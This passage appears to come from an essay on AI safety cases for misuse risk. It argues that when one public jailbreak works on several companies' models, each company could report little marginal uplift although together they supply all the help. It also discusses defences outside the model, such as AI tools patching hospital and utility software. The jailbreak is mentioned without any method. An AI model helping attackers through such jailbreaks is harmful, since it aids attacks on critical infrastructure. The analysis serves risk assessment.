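For a single company, that is consistent with measuring uplift, but it becomes a problem when several companies reason the same way. Suppose four companies sell equally capable models, and the same public jailbreak works on all of them. Taking any one model off the market would change almost nothing, so each company could truthfully report almost no uplift, although together they supply all the help. The companies would have to be assessed as a group, and none of them can make the argument for the whole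 group alone.

Measures outside the model can reduce this shared risk. Clymer and colleagues leave them out of their safety case, but note that their uplift model could represent them as a lower chance of success or less damage per success. For example, AI tools could find and fix flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use. Attackers would then have less to exploit, whichever company's model they had jailbroken, even if it was an open-weight model that nobody can patch.
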